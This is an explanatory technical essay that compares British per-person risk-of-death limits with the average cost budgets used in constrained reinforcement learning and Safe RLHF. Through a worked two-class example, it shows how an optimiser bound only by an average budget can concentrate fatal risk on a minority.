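# Individual-risk limits and population-average cost budgets for automated systems that serve many people

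## What a per-person limit and an average budget each measure

Individual-risk limits and average cost budgets both limit how much harm an automated system may do to the people it serves. An individual-risk limit, or per-person limit, caps each person's probability of being killed by the system, or harmed in some other stated way, within a stated period, usually a year. An average budget caps expected harm summed over everyone and expressed per run of the system or per person. British regulators developed per-person limits for nuclear power stations and later applied the approach to other industries. Average budgets have become the usual way to write a safety requirement into systems that use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score.

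Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a large city. A passenger may want to know how likely the service is to kill her this year, while the company's engineers are more likely to ask how much harm it does per ride, on average. Both questions concern the same crashes, and someone with a full enough model of who rides where, and in what conditions, could answer either. But the engineers' average alone isn't enough to calculate the passenger's risk.

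### Policies, episodes and costs

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its action in each situation. Here, the system has learned that rule from data or by trial and error. An episode is one complete run, such as a taxi ride, a course of treatment or a conversation. Cost is a number that records harm. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give each step of an episode a cost of zero or more and add these to get the episode's cost. What a unit of cost represents depends on the task. In their simulated running tasks, a step costs 1 if the body exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise, so an episode of 1,000 steps can cost anything from 0 to 1,000. For deaths, we can use a cruder convention in which an episode costs 1 if the system kills the person it is serving and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of an episode is then the probability of death in it, so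 the engineers' measure has the same units as the regulators'.

In HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for the general public, risk means the chance of one particular unwanted event, either over a stated length of time or arising from a stated situation. A risk of 1 in 10,000 means nothing until one knows of what, and over how long. Individual risk per annum, according to NTNU's *Risk Metrics*, a glossary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, is the probability that a specific or hypothetical individual dies from a given hazard or activity during one year. (The hypothetical individual is an assessor's device: a pattern of exposure stands in for a named person.)

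Write rᵢ for the individual risk of person i, and N for the number of people the system serves. Two further quantities follow:

- average risk = (1/N) Σ rᵢ
- total expected harm = Σ rᵢ

Total expected harm is the expected number of deaths in the year. This holds even when deaths come in clusters, as when one crash kills four passengers, because expectations add whether or not the events are independent. NTNU calls this number "potential loss of life" and, for a workplace of n people who all face the same risk, gives it as n times the individual risk. If the risks differ, the total is the sum of the individual risks.

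The same individual risk can produce very different numbers of deaths. If every customer faces a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected toll is one death every ten years for a service with 10,000 customers and a thousand deaths a year for one with 100 million. HSE warns that individual risk is not an adequate measure of total risk, because the number of people at risk also matters. US federal regulations on rocket launches limit both. Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, a launch may not expose any member of the public to a probability of casualty above 1 in a million, and the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole may not exceed 1 in 10,000. A hundred people at the individual limit would be enough to reach the collective limit. If 10,000 people are exposed, their average risk has to be at least a hundred times lower than the individual limit.

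### From one ride to one year

Engineers count per episode and regulators usually count per year, so one needs a conversion. Let q be the probability that a single episode kills the passenger, and n the number of episodes she takes in a year. She survives the year only if she survives every episode, which gives

r = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ nq, when nq is small.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) puts the risk of death in hang-gliding at 1 in 116,000 flights, assuming that each member of the sport's association flies 50 times a year. Multiplying the risk per flight by 50 gives an annual risk of about 1 in 2,300, which is within about 0.02% of the exact formula's answer. This shortcut fails when the product is large. For 100 episodes at 1 in 100 each, it gives a 100% risk of death, but the true figure is about 63%. It always overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it.

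The choice of unit can change how two activities compare. The same table lists rock climbing at 1 death in 320,000 climbs. At 20 climbs a year per climber, that is about 1 in 16,000 a year. A flight is therefore nearly three times as dangerous as a climb, but a year of flying is about seven times as dangerous as a year of climbing. HSE prefers risk per kilometre or per journey for comparing travel by air, road and rail, and reserves annual figures for hazards, such as lightning, that almost everyone faces all the time.

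Both factors in the product vary from person to person. One passenger takes 500 rides a year and another takes five; one travels on quiet streets by day, another on fast roads at night. Each person's annual risk is therefore rᵢ ≈ nᵢqᵢ, and there is no reason to expect these risks to cluster around their average. Ordinary mortality gives some idea of the possible spread. In HSE's figures for the United Kingdom in 1999, the annual risk of death from all causes was 1 in 97 over the entire population, 1 in 6,907 for boys aged 5 to 14, and 1 in 36 for men aged 65 to 74. The population average was about seventy times the boys' risk and well under half the men's.

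### The budget as an optimisation problem

The standard model for learning under a budget is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process describes a system that moves from situation to situation, where the next situation depends, partly by chance, on the present one and on the action the system takes. Each step earns a reward. The constrained version, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999, adds costs and a ceiling on them. In words: of all the policies whose expected cost stays within the budget, find the one with the highest expected reward. In symbols, with π for the policy, R and C for the total reward and total cost of an episode, and b for the budget:

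maximise E[R] over π, subject to E[C] ≤ b.

Many versions discount later steps, so a death late in an episode would count for less than 1 and expected cost would no longer be a probability. The totals here are undiscounted, as they are when Tetteh and Fleming evaluate a finished policy.

Everything turns on what the E averages over. In Tetteh and Fleming's account three things vary from one episode to the next: the starting situation, the actions that the policy picks (a policy may choose at random), and the way the world responds. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose policies do not randomise, average over the starting situation and random disturbances only. People do not appear in either list. They come in through the starting situation, because a taxi ride begins with some particular passenger at some particular place and hour. One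 can make them visible by splitting the expectation:

E[C] = Σ wᵢ E[C | person i],

where wᵢ is person i's share of all episodes. The budget constrains this weighted sum and none of its terms separately. Frequent riders weigh more in it than occasional ones. To turn a budget per episode into a budget on average annual risk per person, one multiplies by the average number of episodes per person, so that with 50 rides each, 1 death in 5 million rides is the same requirement as an average annual risk of 1 in 100,000.

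Researchers in the field know that an average cost can stay within budget even when some cases are very bad. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and costs 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, observe that even an optimal solution to a CMDP may mix rare catastrophes with long stretches of excessive caution. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which presents a method for robots and other controlled machines, addresses the same problem by replacing the aggregate constraint with one that has to hold at every step.

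These criticisms, however, concern how costs are distributed over episodes, not over people. The ten costly runs in the example might fall on passengers at random, so that everyone faces the same risk, or on the same few passengers every time. The distribution of costs over episodes is identical in the two cases. When cost is 0 or 1, even some of the stricter alternatives to an average budget do not help. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) considers the expectation constraint alongside a chance constraint, which keeps the probability of exceeding a cost threshold below some δ, and an almost-sure constraint, which requires that probability to be zero. If the only harm is death, the probability of exceeding a threshold of zero equals the expected cost, so the chance constraint is equivalent to the average budget. The almost-sure constraint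 does protect each person, but it does so by requiring that nobody face any risk, which few useful services could achieve.

Language models can be trained under the same kind of budget. Safe RLHF is a method that trains a model to be helpful within a limit on harm. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) formulates it, the constraint keeps expected cost below a threshold, averaged over prompts and over the model's random answers to them. Costs may be negative, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". Effects on users can also cancel out in an average. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being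 for some, worse for others and little difference for the rest. The finding is a correlation, but it shows how an average near zero could hide opposite outcomes. Deaths cannot cancel out in this way, so their average can hide only how they are distributed among people.

### A population in two classes

A hypothetical example makes the last point precise. A system serves each of 1,000,000 people in either a cautious mode, which has no risk or benefit, or a fast mode, whose risk and benefit depend on the person's class.

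| | People | Benefit of fast mode to each | Annual risk of death in fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 990,000 | 1 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Class B | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The units of benefit are arbitrary and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic; no real taxi has a mode with zero risk. The per-person limit is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. The average budget is 1 in 100,000 a year, or ten expected deaths among a million people. Fast mode for everyone would mean 19.8 expected deaths in class A and ten in class B, almost three times the budget, so the system can't use it for everyone.

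The system could limit its use of fast mode so that everyone has the same risk. If it uses fast mode half the time for people in class A and one hundredth of the time for people in class B, each person's annual risk is 1 in 100,000. Expected annual deaths are 9.9 in class A and 0.1 in class B, for a total of ten.

Or it could keep class A in cautious mode throughout and give class B fast mode throughout. Now 990,000 people face no risk and 10,000 people face 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths are again ten, and the average is again 1 in 100,000. (An optimiser is not indifferent between the two arrangements, since class B gains so much more from fast mode.)

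If deaths are independent, the yearly toll varies around ten in almost exactly the same way under both arrangements, so an operator who saw only the toll could hardly tell which was in force. To see the difference, the operator would have to sort the deaths by class. Under the even arrangement, one death in class B is expected every ten years, whereas under the concentrated one, all of the deaths every year are in class B.

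The average budget would also allow ten people to face certain death if the other 999,990 faced no risk. Nearly 100,000 people, a tenth of the population, could each be slightly above the per-person limit if everyone else's risk were close enough to zero. The average can also change when nobody's risk does. If the operator signs up another million customers and serves them all in cautious mode, the average halves to 1 in 200,000, but the 10,000 people in class B still face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of deaths is still ten. HSE faced this problem when the inspector at a public inquiry proposed a ceiling on the average risk to workers at a nuclear plant. It kept the figure as a check for managers but declined to make it a standard of tolerability, because the result depended entirely on whether one counted temporary staff, contractors and people who did no radiation work.

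The per-person limit does distinguish between the two arrangements. One gives everyone a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, while the other gives people in class B a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. But a policy can also satisfy the per-person limit and exceed the average budget. If the system uses fast mode for all of class A and cautious mode for all of class B, nobody's risk exceeds 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the limit, but the expected number of deaths is about twenty a year.

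## How safety regulators define and set a limit for each person

British regulators have used the per-person limit in the two-class example, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, since 1988. It grew out of a planning inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, concluded in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how the state regulated nuclear safety, and he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. Until then, according to HSE, people had tended to let experts judge the size of industrial risks, and some of those experts thought that public discussion would only provoke objections. HSE published its guidelines in 1988 and revised them in 1992 after a second inquiry, which concerned a station at Hinkley Point. In 2001 it set out a general version of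 the framework for the hazards of work.

### Three regions and the figures that divide them

HSE calls a risk tolerable if people are willing to live with it for some benefit, provided they can trust that somebody is controlling it, and acceptable if they would take it more or less as it stands. It sorts risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and the operator must change or stop the activity unless there are exceptional reasons for keeping it. In the middle region, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a duty known as ALARP. In the bottom region, the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator would not usually ask the operator to reduce it further.

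In law, ALARP requires an operator to pay for a further precaution unless the expense is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE expects operators to spend proportionately more as a risk approaches the upper limit, and staying under the limit is not enough. A constrained Markov decision process has no equivalent requirement, because a policy that uses its whole cost budget satisfies the constraint just as well as one that uses none of it.

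The upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. HSE chose this figure because it was about the highest risk that any substantial group in British industry ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE judged that the limit for members of the public should be at least ten times lower and set it at 1 in 10,000, which happened to be about the average annual risk of dying in a traffic accident. The broadly acceptable region begins at 1 in a million a year for both groups. This is roughly the risk of electrocution at home and far below the overall risk of death, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

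HSE chose these figures by comparing them with risks that people already seemed to tolerate, not by using a formula, and it accepts that another society, or the same one later, might choose different figures. Michael Barnes, who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum risk from any large plant in any industry, but it adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, reasoning that a new station could achieve it.

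HSE gives two reasons for setting a worker's limit ten times higher than the public's. Workers know about the risks they run and have some choice about taking them, whereas the public has no choice. The public also includes people who are especially susceptible to harm. Some people don't fit clearly into either group. A passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen to ride in it, but she probably knows much less about its dangers than a radiation worker knows about radiation, and she may be frail. A pedestrian whom the taxi passes has made no choice. The two-class example uses the stricter public limit for everyone.

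### Why the upper limit rests on equity

According to HSE, regulators decide how much risk to allow by using one of three "pure" criteria or a mixture of them. An equity-based criterion assumes that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this usually becomes a maximum risk to which anyone may be exposed. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the money value of the harm it would prevent. A technology-based criterion requires the operator to install state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

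HSE finds fault with each of the three criteria when it is used alone. Equity can lead assessors to assume unrealistic worst cases, so that they overestimate risks and operators spend too much on reducing them. Technology ignores cost, so a furniture maker would need the clean rooms of a medicines factory. Utility leaves out ethical considerations and sets no upper limit on anyone's risk. The framework therefore combines the three. Equity governs the top region, utility predominates in the other two, and technology has a supporting role in all three regions.

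The equity limit can require an operator to reduce a risk even when a comparison of costs and benefits would not justify the precaution. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million for most purposes. Suppose a precaution would cut one resident's annual risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would prevent 0.0009 expected deaths a year, worth £900 at HSE's valuation. If it cost £20,000 a year, it would fail the comparison, and might still fail with a generous weighting in favour of safety. But the resident's present risk is ten times the public limit, so unless there are exceptional reasons, the operator must pay for the precaution, find another one or stop.

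Like the utility criterion, an average budget sets no separate limit on each person's risk, because it caps only the total across people. The resident objects that her own risk is too high, and a low risk to her neighbours does not address that objection.

### Guidelines that "rarely bite"

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that the limits are not set in law, though industry has widely accepted them for many years. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. For instance, it allows emergency crews to briefly run intolerable risks while saving lives.

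HSE also says that the upper limits "rarely bite". One reason is that a hazard serious enough to reach them usually provokes public concern, which then influences the decision more than the limit does. Another is that HSE derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries keep risks much lower.

Recent figures support this. In *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), HSE provisionally counts 126 workers killed in accidents in the year to March 2026. That is 0.37 per 100,000 workers, or about 1 in 270,000, so the average worker's risk is about 1/270 of the limit. Over the past five years, the rate in agriculture, forestry and fishing has been 21 times the rate for all industries, or roughly 8 in 100,000 (1 in 12,500). This is about a twelfth of the limit, and close to HSE's 1999/2000 figure of 1 in 12,984 for the same industries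 excluding sea fishing.

These statistics count only accidents other than road accidents, so they omit deaths from disease. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, around a hundred times the number of fatal accidents. Spread over today's workforce of some 34 million, that would be about 38 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, more than a third of the limit. The comparison is rough, because many of these people worked decades ago in conditions that no longer exist. It still matters because HSE first drew up the limit for radiation workers, whose main risk is cancer.

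Accidents at work also killed 104 members of the public in 2025/26, not counting patients and care users in England. In a population of about 67 million, that is an average risk of death of around 1.5 in a million, not far above the broadly acceptable level.

The government is now reconsidering how regulators use the framework. A taskforce that reviewed nuclear regulation in 2025 recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In March 2026 ministers promised an independent expert panel on how to interpret the framework, in a statement carried by Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). The clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late by the end of September, according to an analysis reported in Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering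 nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). The Office for Nuclear Regulation is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety and expects to publish them in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

### Whose risk the figure describes

Every rate in the comparison above is a group average, which can hide higher risks to some people in the group. HSE gives the example of domestic gas use in Great Britain. Between 1994 and 1999, the annual risk of death from it, by fire, explosion or carbon monoxide, averaged 1 in 1,510,000 across the population. That is below the broadly acceptable level, so the average alone did not require HSE to act. But some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks on their gas heating, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded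 with firm enforcement and publicity about annual checks.

HSE does not say how high the tenants' risk was, and attributes its decision to "societal concerns" that override averages. The national average is compatible with some people facing a risk at or above the public limit. If the whole risk had fallen on one person in 151, each of them would have faced a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the public limit. If it had fallen on one person in 1,000, each would have faced about 1 in 1,500. If the risk to tenants of negligent landlords had been calculated and found to be high enough, HSE would have had a reason to act on grounds of individual risk alone.

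A risk figure therefore needs a description of the people it applies to. HSE remarks that it would be meaningless to quote a national average risk of 1 in 20 million for hang-gliding, when almost nobody hang-glides. HSE also sees three difficulties with making the description so specific that every actual person is assessed separately, with their own health, habits and circumstances. A regulator often has to decide before anyone faces the hazard, separate assessments would take enormous effort, and it would be hard to draw general lessons from so many individual cases.

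Assessors therefore usually work with a hypothetical person, someone in a fixed relation to the hazard. For chemicals that do harm through long exposure, this may be a healthy worker who spends exactly forty hours a week on the job. For an industrial plant it may be someone at a particular distance from the fence. HSE describes the calculation for such a plant. The assessor estimates how often each kind of failure will occur, what it would release, where the weather would carry it, whether the person would be indoors, and what harm the resulting dose would do. The contributions of all the failures then add up:

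risk to person h ≈ Σ (annual frequency of failure k) × (probability that failure k kills h).

The sum is a good approximation when the result is small. The failure frequencies are the same for everybody, but the second factor depends on h, so the same plant can pose very different risks to different hypothetical persons.

Assessors usually need to consider more than one hypothetical person. For a nuclear site, HSE suggests three, each with the habits that would lead to the highest realistic dose by one route. For direct radiation from normal operation, the person is a child who never leaves the nearest house. For routine discharges, it is someone who eats as much as is plausible of the local food that the discharges affect most. For accidents, it is someone who stays at the worst spot throughout a release, in the worst weather. For a taxi service, assessors might need a commuter who rides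 twice a day on fast roads, a passenger who takes a long time to get out at the kerb, and a pedestrian who lives on the busiest route.

Using a hypothetical person has some practical advantages. People can compare their own circumstances with that person's to judge whether they are at more or less risk. Because the exposure is fixed in advance, an employer also can't make a dangerous job look safe by replacing staff so often that nobody does it for long. HSE still wants a check on whether the actual people fit the hypothetical person's profile. If precautions that protect the hypothetical person would not protect the actual people, the operator may need stricter ones.

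When a developer proposes housing near a major chemical plant, there are no residents to assess yet, so HSE advises the planning authority on the basis of the risk to a hypothetical resident. In most cases it advises against any significant development if that person's risk of death would be more than 10 in a million a year, and raises no safety objection if the risk would be under 1 in a million. Between these levels it examines the proposal more closely, including the number of people, their vulnerability and how long they would be there. HSE uses somewhat different criteria for schools, hospitals and old people's homes. The threshold of 10 in a million is a tenth of the general public limit. HSE justifies this caution on the grounds that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with altering a site where people already live.

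### The reference-class problem

HSE can choose its hypothetical persons by judgement, but the choice affects the calculated risk, and statisticians have long known that no choice is uniquely correct. Dawid (2018) illustrates this reference-class problem in *On Individual Risk* with the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. One could use the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or narrow the group to those who also smoke as he does, and then to those who also eat as much fruit, drink as much and exercise as much. Each group gives a different rate, and each rate has some claim to be Sam's risk.

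If we calculated Sam's risk from the death rate among people who match Sam in every respect, it would be either 1 or 0. As the description grows more detailed, fewer people match it, until only Sam is left, and Sam will either die within the year or survive. Dawid makes the same point with a coin toss. Given the exact position and motion of every molecule in the thumb, the coin and the air, one could perhaps predict the result with certainty, and the probability of heads would again be 1 or 0, though he leaves open whether quantum effects would prevent this. Nobody means such a detailed description when they speak of risk, so Dawid considers whether the figure might settle at a sensible value if one added only "appropriate" information, but he finds little evidence that it would.

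The extreme case, where each person's risk is either 0 or 1, would be useless for setting a safety limit. Only the people who die would have a risk above 1 in 10,000, so that limit would amount to a ban on all deaths, like the almost-sure constraint.

Dawid's more constructive suggestion is to start with the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster uses a stated body of information to give each person a probability of death. One can then test whether the forecasts are calibrated. Of the people given a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 10,000 should die. This must hold within every subgroup that the forecaster could identify from her information, since otherwise she is ignoring something she knows. Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass the test, their forecasts must converge in the long run. The result does not fix any one person's risk exactly, and no forecasting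 method is guaranteed to pass. But it gives individual risk a definite meaning, relative to a body of information.

When the information changes, so does the risk, though the old and new figures stay connected. Write p for a person's risk on the coarser information and q for the risk on the finer. Among all the people with the same p, the values of q will vary, but they average out to p:

E[q | coarser information] = p.

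An assessor's risk figure for a class of people is an average over different risks within the class that the assessor has not distinguished. If the assessor checks a per-person limit class by class, the limit is therefore an average budget for each class.

### Matching the policy's information

An assessor who puts residents of the same street in one class may miss differences between them. With a chemical plant, this may do only modest damage, because a gas cloud does not respond to who they are. A learned policy, however, chooses actions according to what it observes about the people it serves, so if it observes something that the assessor does not, it can give very different risks to people in the same class.

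Suppose that in the two-class example, class A is in cautious mode and class B is in fast mode. The policy can tell the classes apart, but the assessor knows only each person's age and district. One person in every hundred belongs to class B, whatever their age or district. The assessor will find a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, for every age group in every district. This finding is perfectly calibrated on the assessor's information, but everyone in class B is still at ten times the limit. Smaller districts or narrower age bands would not help, because the policy acts on class, which is unrelated to age and district.

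If a coarse assessment shows that the average for a class is a tenth of the limit, then, as with the whole population, at most a tenth of the class can be at or above the limit. This bounds the number of people over the limit but gives very little information about how far over it they are.

To apply the limit to each person, then, the assessor has to divide people at least as finely as the policy does. If x stands for everything that the policy can observe about a person, the requirement is

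r(x) ≤ L for every value of x that occurs,

where r(x) is the annual risk of a person with those characteristics and L is the limit. It isn't enough for the average of r(x) over some larger class to be below L. In HSE's terms, the assessor needs a hypothetical person for each kind of person whom the policy can treat differently. This also gives a reason to stop short of Dawid's extreme. When the policy chooses how to drive, it does not know that a tyre will burst or that another driver will look away, so a risk that depends only on its information will usually lie well between 0 and 1.

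An assessor should use at least as much information about people as the policy does, and sometimes more, because equal treatment can produce unequal risks. Suppose a policy can't distinguish the two classes and uses fast mode equally often for everyone. Using fast mode all the time would exceed the average budget almost threefold, so the policy can use it only about a third of the time. Class A then faces a risk of about 1 in 150,000, while class B, which is more vulnerable to the same treatment, faces about 1 in 3,000, more than three times the per-person limit. An assessor who knows of such a difference should take it into account even if the policy does not. Dawid advises using deeper information, where it is available, in preference to a cruder average.

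Risk limits for small groups are hard to verify because there is too little data. To show by counting deaths, with 95% confidence, that a group's risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, an assessor needs about 30,000 person-years without a single death. A policy that uses dozens of characteristics may divide its users into groups of a few people each, which are too small to ever produce such a record. The assessor then has to estimate r(x) with a model, much as nuclear engineers estimate the frequency of accidents that have never happened. The finer the division, the harder it is to check the model against outcomes. Dawid accepts that it may sometimes be better to deliberately use less information, giving up some precision about individuals to get forecasts that can be tested.

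With a learned policy, however, restricting only the assessor's information recreates the problem of the hidden class, so the designer would have to withhold the same information from the policy. In the example, a policy that could not tell the classes apart would have to limit fast mode to a tenth of the time for everyone to keep class B within the limit of 1 in 10,000, whereas a policy that could tell them apart would need to do so only for class B.

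## How an average budget leads an optimiser to concentrate risk

A policy that can distinguish class A from class B could keep everyone in class B within the per-person limit. If its only safety requirement is an average budget, it will instead use the distinction to put all of them at ten times that limit.

### One price for everybody's risk

Let uᵢ be the benefit of serving person i in fast mode all year, sᵢ the annual risk of death that this would cause, and fᵢ the share of the time, from 0 to 1, for which the policy uses fast mode for that person. Individual risk is then rᵢ = fᵢsᵢ. Write D for the number of expected deaths that the budget allows, which is the average budget multiplied by the number of people. The problem is to

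maximise Σ fᵢuᵢ subject to Σ fᵢsᵢ ≤ D.

The usual method is to drop the constraint and charge for risk instead. The optimiser sets a multiplier λ, a price per expected death, and maximises the Lagrangian:

Σ fᵢuᵢ − λ(Σ fᵢsᵢ − D) = Σ fᵢ(uᵢ − λsᵢ) + λD.

On the right-hand side each person has a term of their own, and λD is the same for every policy, so the optimiser can settle each person's case separately. If uᵢ − λsᵢ is positive, more fast mode is always better and fᵢ should be 1. If it is negative, fᵢ should be 0. This gives a threshold rule:

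fast mode for person i if uᵢ/sᵢ > λ, cautious mode if uᵢ/sᵢ < λ.

When the two sides are equal, any value of fᵢ does equally well. The optimiser then adjusts λ until expected deaths come to D.

There is only one λ because the only constraint is on the sum of everyone's risk. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore adds λ/10,000 to the optimiser's penalty, whether it falls on someone who faced no risk before or on someone already far above the per-person limit.

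Economists have used this rule for decades. In *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973) consider an agency that has 70 units of some resource and five possible projects, which yield 4, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.75 units of benefit per unit of resource. The agency should take them in that order. The first two projects use 50 units, and the remaining 20 cover two-thirds of the next, so the cutoff is 2. This cutoff is also the value of λ, the benefit the agency would gain from one more unit of resource.

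Mathematicians call this a fractional knapsack problem, after a traveller who fills a bag of limited capacity with the items worth most per kilogram. In *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026), the items are people, such as unemployed workers whom an agency might train. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (Pillai, 2026) derives the same threshold for deciding which users should see an advertisement, and *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) applies a similar ranking to cases like subsidised insurance, where each recipient's cost is unknown in advance. The optimiser in these cases allocates money, which benefits the people on whom it spends most, but an optimiser that allocates a budget of expected deaths is most likely to kill the people who receive the largest shares.

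Solutions of this kind also tend to be all or nothing. Cerulli's problem has two overall constraints, a budget and a minimum number of people to treat, and he proves that there is an optimal solution in which at most two people receive a fractional treatment. With only a budget, the same argument reduces this to at most one. An optimiser can therefore give almost everyone either full exposure or none, without doing worse than if it spread a little risk across everybody.

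### The solution of the two-class example

In class A, fast mode gives a benefit of 1 at a risk of 2 in 100,000, or 50,000 units of benefit per expected death. In class B, it gives a benefit of 100 at a risk of 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 units per expected death. The optimiser therefore starts with class B. Putting all 10,000 of its members in fast mode uses the whole budget of ten expected deaths a year, so class A stays in cautious mode.

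The total benefit is 1,000,000 units. No policy can do better, because fast mode yields at most 100,000 units per expected death and the budget allows only ten expected deaths. The even arrangement, in which everyone faces a risk of 1 in 100,000, yields about half as much, with 495,000 units in class A and 10,000 in class B.

This is the concentrated arrangement described earlier, with everyone in class B at ten times the public limit. It required no ill will towards class B and no mistake, since the estimates of benefit and risk are correct. The optimiser assigned class B fifty times the cost per person that it would have assigned class A, but still put the risk on class B because the benefit there was a hundred times greater.

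Tightening the budget is a clumsy remedy. With a budget of five expected deaths a year, the optimiser would still use all of it on class B, perhaps by keeping every member in fast mode half the time, which would leave each at five times the limit. To bring class B down to the limit of 1 in 10,000 this way, an engineer would have to cut the budget to one expected death a year. Class A would then get no fast mode, although its risk in fast mode was never more than a fifth of the limit. Even then, the optimiser could do just as well by keeping 1,000 members of class B in fast mode all year, at ten times the limit, and the other 9,000 in cautious mode.

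### How training reaches the same solution

A reinforcement learner does not start with a table of benefits and risks. In the common method that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, training alternates between two steps. The policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and then λ moves in proportion to the gap between measured average cost and the budget:

λ ← λ + α(average cost − budget), never falling below zero,

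where α sets the size of the step. If cost is over budget, the price rises.

Suppose λ starts at zero in the two-class example, and the policy adapts fully each time λ changes. Everyone gets fast mode, expected deaths are 29.8 a year, and λ begins to rise. The policy stays the same until λ passes 50,000. At 60,000, a year of fast mode is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 for a person in class A and 100 − 60 = 40 for a person in class B. The policy withdraws fast mode from class A, expected deaths fall to ten a year, and λ stops rising. Any λ between 50,000 and 100,000 would produce the same policy.

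After training, the system no longer uses fast mode for the people whose risk was well below the per-person limit, but still uses it for those whose risk was far above it. Class B's risk is the same as before the constraint had any effect, but its share of the deaths has risen from about a third to all of them.

The update for λ cannot correct this. Tetteh and Fleming point out that it depends only on the size of the violation, so two policies with the same mean cost get the same correction even if their costs are distributed differently. Their argument is about episodes, but it also applies to people. They add that when the policy is a neural network, the method does not guarantee that even the mean will stay within budget.

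Designers of language models have considered stricter constraints but chosen averages for practical reasons. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) starts with a requirement that every response to every prompt be harmless, then replaces it with a limit on expected cost, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of all possible responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, but the penalty still depends on the average. The paper argues that a constraint on each response would make the optimisation brittle, since the worst violation would drive it.

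The "safety compensation" described earlier also follows from weighting costs by λ, because a negative cost then adds to the policy's objective. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* gives the example of two prompts whose answers have costs of −10 and 5. A policy could lower the average cost by making the first answer even more cautious, without making the second prompt's user any safer.

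### When the risk does not concentrate

An average budget leads an optimiser to shift risk towards a minority if people differ in benefit per unit of risk, the policy's inputs distinguish them, and the budget binds.

Suppose fast mode gave class B a benefit of 50 instead of 100. Both classes would then yield 50,000 units per expected death, and every way of using the full budget would produce 500,000 units, so the optimiser could concentrate risk or spread it without changing the total. If class B's benefit were 40, the optimiser would choose class A first. It could put half a million people from class A in fast mode all year, and nobody's risk would exceed 2 in 100,000. So differences in benefit per expected death lead to a breach of the per-person limit only where the people with the highest ratios also have high risks. This may happen in medicine, when the sickest patients have the most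 to gain from an aggressive treatment and are also the most likely to die of it.

The example assumes that each hour of fast mode is worth as much as the one before. Diminishing returns would spread the risk more evenly. If a person in class B got 80 of the 100 units from the first quarter of the year's fast mode, that quarter would yield 320,000 units per expected death and the rest only about 27,000. The optimiser would give class B only that quarter and use the rest of the budget on class A. Class B's risk would fall to 1 in 4,000, still two and a half times the limit. Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource Allocation*, study projects whose returns first increase with investment and then decrease, and find that a small enough budget should all go to one project. By the same logic, if a course of treatment gave no benefit until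 it was complete, an optimiser might concentrate risk even among identical patients.

If the policy cannot distinguish the classes, it has to treat everyone alike, and benefit falls to about 668,000 units. Class B is still over the limit, as the previous section showed, but that is because its members are more vulnerable to the same treatment, not because the optimiser gives them riskier treatment.

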